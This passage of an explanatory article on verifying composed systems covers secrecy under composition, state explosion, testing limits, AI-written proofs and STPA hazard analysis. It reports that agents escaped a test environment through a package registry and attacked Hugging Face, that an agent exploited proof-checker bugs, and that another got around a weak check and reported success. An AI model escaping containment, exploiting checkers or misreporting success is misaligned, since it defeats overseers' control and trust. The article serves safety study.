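| Generalized noninterference | Any possible confidential inputs can occur with any possible public history | Survives | Depends on the systems |
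| Generalized noninference | For every run, there is another with the same public history and no confidential inputs | Survives | Depends on the systems |

The first column of results is consistent with the XOR example. McLean's side-by-side systems share nothing, so any run of one can occur with any run of the other. In the XOR example, the encryption and diagnostic units share a key, which rules out half the combinations of outputs. McLean's definitions also cover only which runs are possible, not how probable they are, so a system can meet them and still give an observer good grounds for a guess.

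McLean advises designers to avoid feedback where they can. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related requirement, still holds when parts are joined without feedback. They also gave a way to preserve noninterference when parts are joined with feedback. A drone needs some feedback, because its controller has to measure the effects of its own commands, but its designers may be able to keep customers' addresses out of that loop.

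Separability survives joining most reliably, but it does not allow public events to affect confidential ones, so a drone that used public weather reports to choose a confidential route would violate it. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, found a less strict requirement that still survives joining in general. Mantel also showed that a joined system can meet secrecy requirements that nobody proved for its parts. In the simplest case, the parts that handle confidential data have no connection to those that handle public data, so the whole system meets most such requirements.

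Several practical program checkers, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce the same secrecy condition. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs that each meet this condition can form an insecure system when they run in parallel, even if both get a fair share of running time.

*Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts working ahead. It cancels the work if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to recover secrets. Processors make several kinds of prediction, such as which branch a program will take and whether a memory read depends on an earlier write. Fabian and colleagues give a short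 program that leaks a secret only if both of these predictions are wrong, so an analysis that models only one kind finds no leak. They developed a way to combine the models, and their tool detected such leaks in small test programs. They also warn that nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly which predictions current processors make, so even a combined model may be incomplete.

### How a more definite design can break secrecy

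Engineers usually start with a specification that leaves some choices open, then settle them one by one, a process called refinement. Each step removes some of the behaviour that the specification allowed. Refinement cannot break a trace property, because if every allowed run satisfies the property, so does every run in any subset of those runs.

Secrecy can fail, as Clarkson and Schneider show with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the output does not reveal it. A programmer then changes the system to always output the secret. Every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one, but now anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

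A drone's specification might similarly allow it to broadcast any six-digit number as a temporary identity. A programmer who uses the last six digits of the customer's phone number follows the specification but reveals the customer's identity. Checking the specification for secrecy would not have caught the leak, because the programmer's choice introduced it.

Some hyperproperties survive refinement, including every requirement whose violations show up in a finite number of finite traces. An example is the rule that flights with the same public inputs must produce the same radio traffic. Generalized noninterference does not always survive, because it requires certain runs to remain possible and refinement may remove them. Engineers who rely on it have to check it again after each design step.

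### Two agents that reach a forbidden capability together

AI agents that can use software tools raise a related question, namely what a group can do if each member is harmless alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an agent as a set of capabilities, together with rules by which some capabilities produce others. A rule may need several inputs at once. Suppose one of a delivery company's agents can look up customers' addresses ($u_1$) and another can look up when customers are away ($u_2$). Anyone with both can list the empty houses ($f$), which the company forbids. The rule is

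$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}.$$

The closure of a set of capabilities, written $\mathrm{cl}$, contains everything that an agent can eventually obtain from it. To compute the closure, an engineer starts with the agent's own capabilities, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears. An agent is safe in this model if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the example,

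$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

This example, in which two agents are safe alone but unsafe together, is the whole proof of Spera's main theorem that joining two safe sets of capabilities does not always give a safe set. The theorem depends on rules that need more than one input. If every rule needed only one, the agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone.

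A program can compute the closure quickly by counting each rule's missing inputs, lowering the count whenever one becomes available, and applying the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time is proportional to $n + mk$ for $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ inputs per rule. An engineer can check a team of agents by pooling their capabilities and running the program once.

Spera's other complexity results are less reliable. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. An engineer can recognise such a set quickly by running the closure program on the whole set, then once for each member with that member left out. Spera claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast method unless P = NP, something most computer scientists doubt. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there may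 be so many. If a forbidden capability needs 20 inputs, and each can come from either of two sources, there are more than a million. Spera proposes preparing this list in advance to speed up later checks, but pooling the capabilities makes the list unnecessary.

Spera also claims that detecting whether any capability emerges from a multi-input rule is P-complete, which would suggest that parallel computing cannot speed it up much. However, the proof covers only whether one particular capability emerges. Another theorem states that each added capability brings diminishing returns, but the paper's own example contradicts this, since adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one capability and adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two. The main theorem does not depend on either claim.

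Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, taken from two public collections, and found at least one multi-input rule in 383 of them (42.6 percent). The share was 47.4 percent in ToolBench G3 and 36.5 percent in TaskBench DAG. Most of these rules are presumably ordinary, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The structure behind the theorem is therefore common in these collections, but the figure does not measure how often agents reach anything harmful. An automatic method identified the rules in ToolBench, and Spera had not yet completed a planned check on two further collections.

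Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several inputs behave this way, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera's claimed contribution is applying the mathematics to AI agents. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent application for the method, which is a reason to look carefully at claims about its practical value.

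In the model, agents also never lose a capability, so it cannot represent a safeguard that withdraws access when two agents start to cooperate. Its results depend on a complete list of rules. If nobody at the delivery company has realised that addresses and absence dates together reveal which houses are empty, the closure program will classify the pair of agents as safe.

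## Why does checking the whole system not settle the matter?

Engineers can often find problems that proofs about separate parts miss by joining the parts and verifying the result. A model with both of the drone's controllers and the supervisor that switches between them reveals the growing error, and a model with both the encryption unit and the log reveals the leak. But a model of a complete drone may be too large to search, and for some kinds of model no algorithm can always give an answer. Testing the real drone avoids the need for a model but can take thousands of years. More computing power would help with some of these obstacles, but others would remain even if it were unlimited.

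### Too many states

A state is a full description of a system at one moment. If ten components of a drone have 1,000 possible states each, the joined drone has up to

$$1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$$

states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 trillion years, and an eleventh component would multiply that by a thousand. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Many combinations can never occur, but engineers often have to search to find out which ones can.

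A team might be able to examine every relevant combination of features if only small groups matter. A drone with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, but more than a billion combinations of all sizes. Checking small groups may not be enough, though. In Rushby's example of three programs on one processor, good results for pairs did not carry over to all three.

A model checker is a program that searches the reachable states of a model for violations of a requirement. It can often avoid visiting them one at a time:

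- Symbolic methods describe many states at once, much as "height below 50 metres" covers thousands of heights.
- Partial order reduction ignores differences in order that do not matter. Ten independent actions can happen in 3,628,800 orders, and the checker needs to try only one.
- Symmetry reduction treats identical parts as interchangeable. In a swarm of 100 identical drones, it rarely matters which one has the flat battery.
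- Abstraction starts with a coarse model. If the checker finds a violation there, it tests whether the violation is real and adds detail if not.
- Bounded model checking searches only runs up to a chosen length, so it can miss a violation that takes longer.

These methods have made large systems checkable, but none works every time. Symbolic methods usually store sets of states as decision diagrams. Ciardo and Zhao (2009) point out in *Parallel symbolic state-space exploration is difficult, but what is the alternative?* that these diagrams can represent many sets compactly, but far from all. A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order in which it lists the variables, and engineers can rarely tell in advance whether the method will work. Partial order reduction suits loosely coupled components, according to *Model checking* (2019). It helps less when components share a processor or a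 battery, because the order of their actions then matters. Such sharing caused several of the drone's failures. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of components.

A proof can avoid the search if someone finds an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the drone must stay at or below 120 metres. Its software allows it to climb only from 118 metres or lower, and it can rise by at most 2 metres before the software checks again. The drone starts on the ground, and if it is within the limit at one check, it stays within it until the next. It therefore never exceeds 120 metres, whatever the states of its other components.

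State explosion is a practical limit. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could check them all. Real machines have billions of bits, which gives them far too many states to check one by one, but an invariant can cover the states that nobody has visited.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

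A drone's physics is continuous, so a model of it can have infinitely many states. The usual model is a hybrid automaton, which combines a finite set of modes, such as cruising and hovering, with quantities that change continuously in each mode. The reachability problem is to decide whether the system can ever get into a given set of states, such as those where the battery is empty in mid-air. This problem is undecidable for general hybrid automata, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model.

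*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) identifies the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. In a rectangular automaton, each quantity changes at a rate between bounds that are fixed in each operating mode. The paper's example is a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second in one valve position and rises by 1 to 3 in the other. An algorithm can always decide reachability for such an automaton if the automaton is initialized, meaning that whenever the bounds on a quantity's rate change, the quantity is reset to a value that does not depend on its old one.

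That condition excludes even a crude model of the drone's battery. Suppose the battery loses 2 to 3 percent of its charge per minute while cruising and 3 to 5 percent while hovering. When the drone starts to hover, the bounds change, but the battery keeps the charge it had.

| Type of model | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|
| Timed automata, in which every clock runs at the same speed | Yes |
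| Initialized rectangular automata | Yes |
| Timed automata with one added stopwatch, a clock that can pause | No |
| Rectangular automata without initialization | No |
| The same, within a time limit, if no quantity can decrease | Yes |
| The same, within a time limit, if quantities can rise and fall | No |
| General hybrid automata | No |

The stopwatch result matters for shared processors because engineers may need a stopwatch to model how much computing time a program has received while others keep interrupting it. Henzinger and colleagues proved the result by showing that an automaton with a stopwatch can simulate a simple machine with two counters, and no general method can determine whether such a machine will stop.

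The two results with a time limit come from *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011). They help with the battery, because a flight has a maximum duration and engineers can track the charge used, which only increases. They do not help with height, which goes up and down.

Even where the problem is decidable, as it is for timed automata and initialized rectangular automata, the known algorithms may take exponentially long, though they need a manageable amount of memory. For linear hybrid automata, a broader class, the problem is semi-decidable, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024). As with patterns in the Game of Life, a program can find a route to the dangerous state if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

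Undecidability rules out a universal checker, but Kang and Kim stress that it does not prevent a proof about a given system. The height limit above is an example. A real flight computer can switch modes only a limited number of times per second, and with a limit on the number of switches, engineers can calculate the reachable states of a rectangular automaton step by step. When the physics is more complicated, they can replace it with bounds that include everything the drone might do. If no behaviour within the bounds is dangerous, the drone is safe in that model. If some behaviour is dangerous, they have to find out whether the real drone can do it or the bounds are too loose.

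### How long a clean test record has to be

Testing the finished drone requires neither a model nor a decision algorithm. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and whether it fails in one hour does not depend on any other hour. The probability of $n$ hours without a failure is then

$$e^{-\lambda n}.$$

After $n$ clean hours, engineers can look for the highest rate that is still plausible. At the usual 95 percent confidence, they reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is where

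$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. The chance that the drone is that reliable also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

Aircraft standards call for about one failure in a billion hours, according to Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, who puts rockets at about one in a million and ordinary, non-critical systems at as many as one in 10,000. The rule gives these test times:

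| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One drone, flying non-stop | 1,000 drones, flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

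The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test flights are like the flights in service, that somebody notices every failure, and that the hours are independent. A thousand flights along one route in the same weather give less evidence than a thousand different flights. The software also has to stay the same, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, collects about 30 million hours in a month. Even with no failures, that supports a bound of only one failure in 10 million hours, and the count starts again if the maker updates the software.

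Even if a program keeps improving as engineers fix its bugs, reaching a very low failure rate can take too much testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The paper also considers systems in which several separately written programs vote on each answer. Reliability would improve quickly if the programs failed independently, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

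Simulation can supply the hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flights at a thousand times normal speed, would get through 3 billion hours in 125 days. However, the result applies to the simulated drone in simulated weather. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argues that all probabilistic models of real surroundings are wrong and that nobody knows by how much. With a learned controller, a small error in such a model can have a huge effect. Simulation therefore avoids the need for billions of hours of real flight, but its result depends on how accurate the model is. It is still a good way to find failures.

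Earlier evidence can also shorten the test. Suppose reviews and experience with similar drones make the engineers 90 percent sure that this one practically never fails. A cautious analyst assumes that otherwise its rate is just above the target of one in a billion. (A much worse drone would be easier to rule out, because it would probably have failed already.) After $n$ clean hours, the probability that the drone is a good one is

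$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-\lambda n}},$$

which reaches 95 percent when $\lambda n$ is about 0.75. The test shrinks from 3 billion hours to 750 million, or about 85,000 years. If the engineers were only 50 percent sure at the start, they would save almost nothing, and if they were already 95 percent sure, they would not need the test.

This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to driverless cars. The analyst states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then takes the most pessimistic answer given by any complete set of beliefs consistent with them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount. But that confidence must be justified, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated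 Tests* (2022) warns that driverless-car software cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

The obstacle to testing a fixed drone in fixed conditions is cost, which is bearable for modest targets. Leahy and colleagues also point out that to check whether a car has less than one accident per million hours, its maker would have to put unverified cars on the road for a long time. They therefore expect engineers to break such a target down into requirements for the sensors, motors and control system, which brings back the problem of showing that the parts together make a safe system.

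### A proof about a model

The proof of the height limit assumed that the drone rises by at most 2 metres between checks. If an updraught lifts it by 3 metres just after it reaches 118 metres, it will be at 121 metres. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to a drone that can rise this fast.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that have to hold before a proof of safety applies to a deployed system:

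| Condition | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts an argument that is not a proof |
| The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent | A false statement can have a proof |
| The definitions are adequate | The proof concerns something other than what people mean by safety |
| The model corresponds to the deployed system | The model is safe but the real system can do something that the model cannot |

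Checkers do have faults. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that could have let it accept false proofs. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two working exploits. Engineers can reduce this risk by running a proof through a second, independent checker. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt about consistency remains in principle. But mathematicians have studied these theories for a century and rely on them for the rest of their work, so a drone company has more pressing risks to address.

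The definitions and the model are harder to check. If "height" in the height limit means height above the launch point, a drone can fly out over a valley and obey the rule while 200 metres above the ground. Mathematics cannot show that this definition is wrong, so people have to compare it with what they want. To find out whether the model matches the real drone, they have to examine the drone and its surroundings.

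Kang and Kim's example of a mismatch is a breach in July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The environment had one component with limited internet access, a registry from which programs could fetch software packages. The testers had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape from the environment as the testers had modelled it would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

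Kang and Kim call a statement assured only if there is a proof of it, so by their definition even 3 billion test hours without a failure provide no assurance. This is stricter than regulators or engineers need to be. A long test record is evidence from the real machine, so it can reveal a mismatch between the machine and the model that no proof about the model would, which is one reason to combine testing with proof.

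For an autonomous system, the match between model and world is hard to establish and does not last. Fisher observes that certification often assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. For a drone in a city, this assumption fails whenever somebody puts up a crane or invents a new kind of kite. Leahy and colleagues note that the system can also change its own surroundings. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis added to the congestion that other robotaxis had to drive through.

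Checking a model of the whole system does not verify its learned perception. Sifakis argues that engineers cannot verify a learned component in the usual sense, because nobody wrote requirements that specify how a dog looks different from a cat. They can still prove that the drone avoids every obstacle its camera software reports. But if the software misses one washing line in a thousand, the proof does not cover that one, and engineers have to measure the miss rate through tests.

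Changes after release can invalidate earlier evidence. Sifakis describes aircraft makers who buy enough processors for an estimated 50 years of production so that they never have to change the certified design, and contrasts them with Tesla, which updates its software monthly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that some researchers have worked out how far safe operation before an update can count as evidence afterwards, but only under assumptions such as that the update was an improvement. A drone that keeps learning in service changes even without an update. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system might one day repeat its own verification, though someone would then have to verify the part that does this.

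Finally, a verifier checks only the requirements that somebody has written down precisely. Sifakis cites a Californian list of 28 abilities that a self-driving car needs, including "Make Appropriate Right-of-Way Decisions", and doubts that anyone can break them down into properties that can be formally proved. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for jaywalkers, and proving that it met its requirements would not have corrected that omission. No calculation can show that a list of requirements is complete, so this is an obstacle in principle, unlike the number of states, which is a practical one. Engineers can reduce omissions through reviews, trials and accident reports.

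### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, engineers rarely proved much about real software, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. In 2026 AI agents began writing them on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing tests, which feed a program many random inputs, into formal statements of the requirements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash, and found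 hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs covered every input up to that size, which testing cannot do. But the requirement not to crash suits almost any program, whereas someone has to write a drone's landing rules specially.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went further towards verifying a whole system. They used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The proof, which has about 1.6 million lines, covers the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of an eight-core computer, including interrupts, disk access and power cuts. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print nothing else except certain error messages. This result depends on the hardware, the kernel and several other programs working together, so it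 spans views that engineers usually verify separately.

The result also has limits. A system that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the real one to check that it does print. They have not yet proved that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which requires comparing runs. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the processor model, the standard for judging the kernel. The organisation behind the processor design had itself adopted that model. Although the agents wrote the proofs, the two researchers planned the approach and helped to design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

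Agents working with less guidance have more trouble with interactions. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, found that their failures were concentrated in requirements that span several modules, protocol consistency, and specialised mathematics. The agents tended to prove requirements one at a time instead of building shared results that later proofs could use. This finding dates from August 2026 and may not hold for long, because progress is rapid.

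Defects that survive a proof show what still needs checking when proofs become easier to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters. A routine for deriving keys had parts in the wrong order but passed every check that the proof required. Only known test cases, trials with other systems, and people reading the specifications could catch such defects, though these methods are weaker than proof. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers protect the specifications from the agents, trust no agent or tool by default, and document every remaining assumption.

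Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the xv6 project supports their conclusion. Better AI also does not remove undecidability. Kang and Kim prove that a search that stops after a limited number of candidates will miss infinitely many answers, however good the program that suggests them. But better AI will find more of the proofs that exist, and a company verifying a single drone may need only one.

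A drone company could therefore now hope to prove far more about its flight software, including how its programs share a processor. Agents can also help write the models, and formalising a model can expose its errors, as it did with the processor. But the proof will still contain figures that someone has to measure, such as the age of a camera reading on a cold day or the strongest updraught between two tower blocks.

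## How do engineers search a design for harmful interactions?

A proof can only cover requirements that somebody has written down. The drone that came down in traffic because its clock was ten seconds fast had obeyed every rule in its specification, but none of those rules covered where it could land. Engineers need to search the design systematically to find such gaps before an accident exposes them. They can start from the drone's commands and ask when each one would be dangerous, or start from a fault tree and look for attacks that could cause the failures it lists.

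### From losses to scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from commands. It treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control, whether or not anything breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people concerned refuse to accept, such as an injury or a leak of customers' addresses. Hazards describe the state of the whole system, for instance "the drone descends onto people or traffic". They should not mention components, because a hazard such as "battery failure" would steer the analysts towards one cause. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
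2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Each has a process model, which is its current picture of whatever it controls, and a way of choosing commands on the basis of that picture.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
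4. **Loss scenarios.** They then work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the motors or after it arrives.

### The drone's "land now" command

In the drone's control structure, the operator sends orders by radio, an authentication program checks them, and the flight software commands the motors. "Land now" is a command from the flight software. STPA asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe:

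| Type | Example for "land now" |
|---|---|
| Command missing | The flight software does not order a landing when the battery is nearly empty and there is clear ground below |
| Command present | It orders a landing while the drone is above a busy road |
| Wrong time or order | It orders a landing only after the battery has become too weak for a controlled descent |
| Wrong duration | It ends the descent three metres up, and the drone hovers there until the battery runs out |

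The last type applies only to commands that continue for some time. Every row includes a context because designers would leave out a command that was always unsafe. "Land now", for example, is harmless or even necessary in most situations.

To explain why the flight software might order the landing above a busy road, analysts following Leveson and Thomas consider a failure of the controller, a flaw in how it chooses commands, an unsafe input from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality. The clock case involves both a wrong process model and a flaw in how commands are chosen. The flight software's process model records the link as lost, although the radio works, and its rule is to land at once whatever is below. The analysts also have to explain how the process model became wrong, so they trace the error back to the rejected message and then to the clock.

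The engineers might not identify the clock as a cause. But they would already have written the missing requirement in the third step, when they turned the unsafe control action into a constraint that the flight software must not order a landing above a road in use. This constraint applies whatever caused the link to drop. It also exposes a gap in the control structure if the flight software receives no information about what is below the drone.

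STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists. In Uber's test car, for example, they would have had to list "does not brake for a pedestrian during the one-second pause", although an operator was supposed to take over.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A fault tree usually traces a hazard to parts that fail. STPA can also trace a hazard to parts that work as specified, because an unsafe control action is a combination of a command and a context, and neither the command nor the context has to involve a fault.

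Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers expected, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its developers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the most likely explanation, not an observed one.)

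Thomas (2024) describes a similar lander failure in STPA's terms. The unsafe control action is "the computer provides the disable-thruster command when the spacecraft is in the air", and the cause is a process model that wrongly places the spacecraft on the ground. An analyst could have identified the unsafe control action without knowing anything about the legs. It is harder to say whether the analyst would then have thought of the legs, because Thomas already knew the cause when constructing the example.

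The handbook reports that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes they found and many more, at much lower cost. It refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence and does not give the comparisons' designs or counts. Leveson, who created STPA, and Thomas, who teaches it, wrote the handbook.

### Why the list may still be incomplete

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. This is plausible, since a command is either missing or present, and a command that is present can also have the wrong timing or duration. (They count a wrong amount or direction under "present".) But analysts still have to think of the contexts that matter, such as the busy road, because no rule generates them all. An analyst who overlooks greenhouse roofs can still fill in all four rows.

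The control structure also omits some interactions. It shows who controls what, but the handbook notes that it does not normally show physical relationships, such as how close parts are to each other or how a fire would spread. No arrow in the diagram connects the drone's battery to the rangefinder next to it, even though the battery could overheat the rangefinder. Two programs that share a processor may not be connected either, because the handbook advises analysts to label controllers by function rather than by hardware. Analysts can still find a problem caused by the shared processor in the fourth step if they ask why a command might come late.

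Engineers also have to decide what to include in the system they analyse. The handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off at the end of the crossing, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst working for the ferry operator would have found this problem only by including the anti-theft devices in passengers' cars.

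Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for the last step, partly to help reviewers look for gaps and partly to help newcomers who get stuck. A fixed structure makes it easier to notice that a known kind of scenario is missing, but it cannot reveal a fact about the drone or its surroundings that nobody on the team knows.

### Adding an attacker

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, extends the method to security. It does not begin with a list of attackers and their techniques. The analysts first establish which states of the system would be harmful, then ask how an attacker could bring them about. In the handbook's version, much of the analysis stays the same:

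| Step | What security adds | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Losses such as leaked information | A stranger learns which customers are receiving medicine |
| Control structure | Nothing | The same diagram serves both teams |
| Unsafe control actions | Nothing | Landing above a busy road is dangerous whoever causes it |
| Loss scenarios | Ways to forge, alter, block or read commands and feedback | An attacker sends an invalid message, and the drone drops the link and lands |

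The security team's attack tree did not include the attack in the last row. In STPA-Sec, that attack appears next to the clock error as another cause of the same unsafe landing.

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for analysing safety and security together. Kolb and colleagues illustrate this with the locked door. The analysts model a person, a lock and a door in one control structure, then check the "lock" command against the requirements for both fire and burglary. They find a problem that was missing from the door's fault and attack trees. If someone engages the lock while the door is open, the door cannot close and anyone can walk in.

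A shared control structure can have a blind spot for security, as Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, found with an autonomous boat. The boat was a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. They had already analysed it with STPA and STPA-Sec, covering four control actions: position, speed, course and access to the boat's systems. They then added five other security methods, one at a time, and counted the new threats:

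| Added method | New threats found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagrams, which show where data enters, moves and is stored | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack trees | 1 |
| Business-process diagrams | 1 |
| A model of social relationships between the people and systems involved | 0 |

Most of the threats found with the data flow diagrams involved missing encryption. STPA-Sec had missed them because it follows control loops, so data links that do not help to steer the boat are easy to leave out. The business-process diagrams showed that a malicious operator could record keystrokes to learn about the cargo, which would leak information even if the boat sailed correctly.

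Torkildson and colleagues also tried doing the security analysis before the safety analysis. They identified more communication links where a breach could cause an unsafe control action, and they recommend this order. The evidence for it is weak, however. The same team was analysing the same boat again, this time with the data flow diagrams, so the order was not the only change. They do not report how many additional unsafe control actions they found, and no independent team repeated either analysis.

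### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of work because the number of questions grows with every controller and command. Several groups have tried using language models, which can work through long lists of questions without fatigue. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports the researchers' impression that language models were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, but they did not measure this.

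In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe free software they built that uses language models to carry out parts of STPA. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy. But an analyst also needs to know which dangers a model leaves out.

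*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary software to address omissions. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the language model also writes the control structure that determines the slots. If the model leaves out the authentication program, the tool creates no slots for that program.

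Comparing the models' answers was difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. A later version compared the words in each answer, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings. The choice of model also matters. When the tool analysed its own design, two strong models together recovered 18 of 21 principles for a good analysis, while a weaker pair recovered 12.

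*SAFARI* (2026) tests language models on a larger scale, with 3,000 cases from the car industry that follow the industry's own method of hazard analysis rather than STPA. The models have to describe hazards and then rate the risk, which takes judgement about traffic, vehicle dynamics and whether a driver could regain control. The benchmark shows a clear gap between these two abilities, so a good score on one is weak evidence of ability in the other.

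### Attack trees under a fault tree

STPA gives no probabilities. Engineers who want them can use an attack-fault tree, which hangs attack trees under those events of a fault tree that an attacker could also cause. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, illustrate this with a drone that crashes into a person. In their fault tree, the crash happens if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7), the software miscalculates the route (0.2) or control messages get lost (0.5). These are illustrative figures, and nobody would fly such a drone. If the events are independent, the probability of a crash is

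$$1 - (1-0.7)(1-0.2)(1-0.5) = 1 - 0.12 = 0.88.$$

Messages can get lost by accident, but an attacker can also flood the drone's computers with traffic. The attacker has to identify the components that receive the messages (0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), which gives $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ if the steps are independent. With both causes in the tree, the probability of losing messages is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.92 = 0.54$, and the probability of a crash becomes

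$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.46 \approx 0.89.$$

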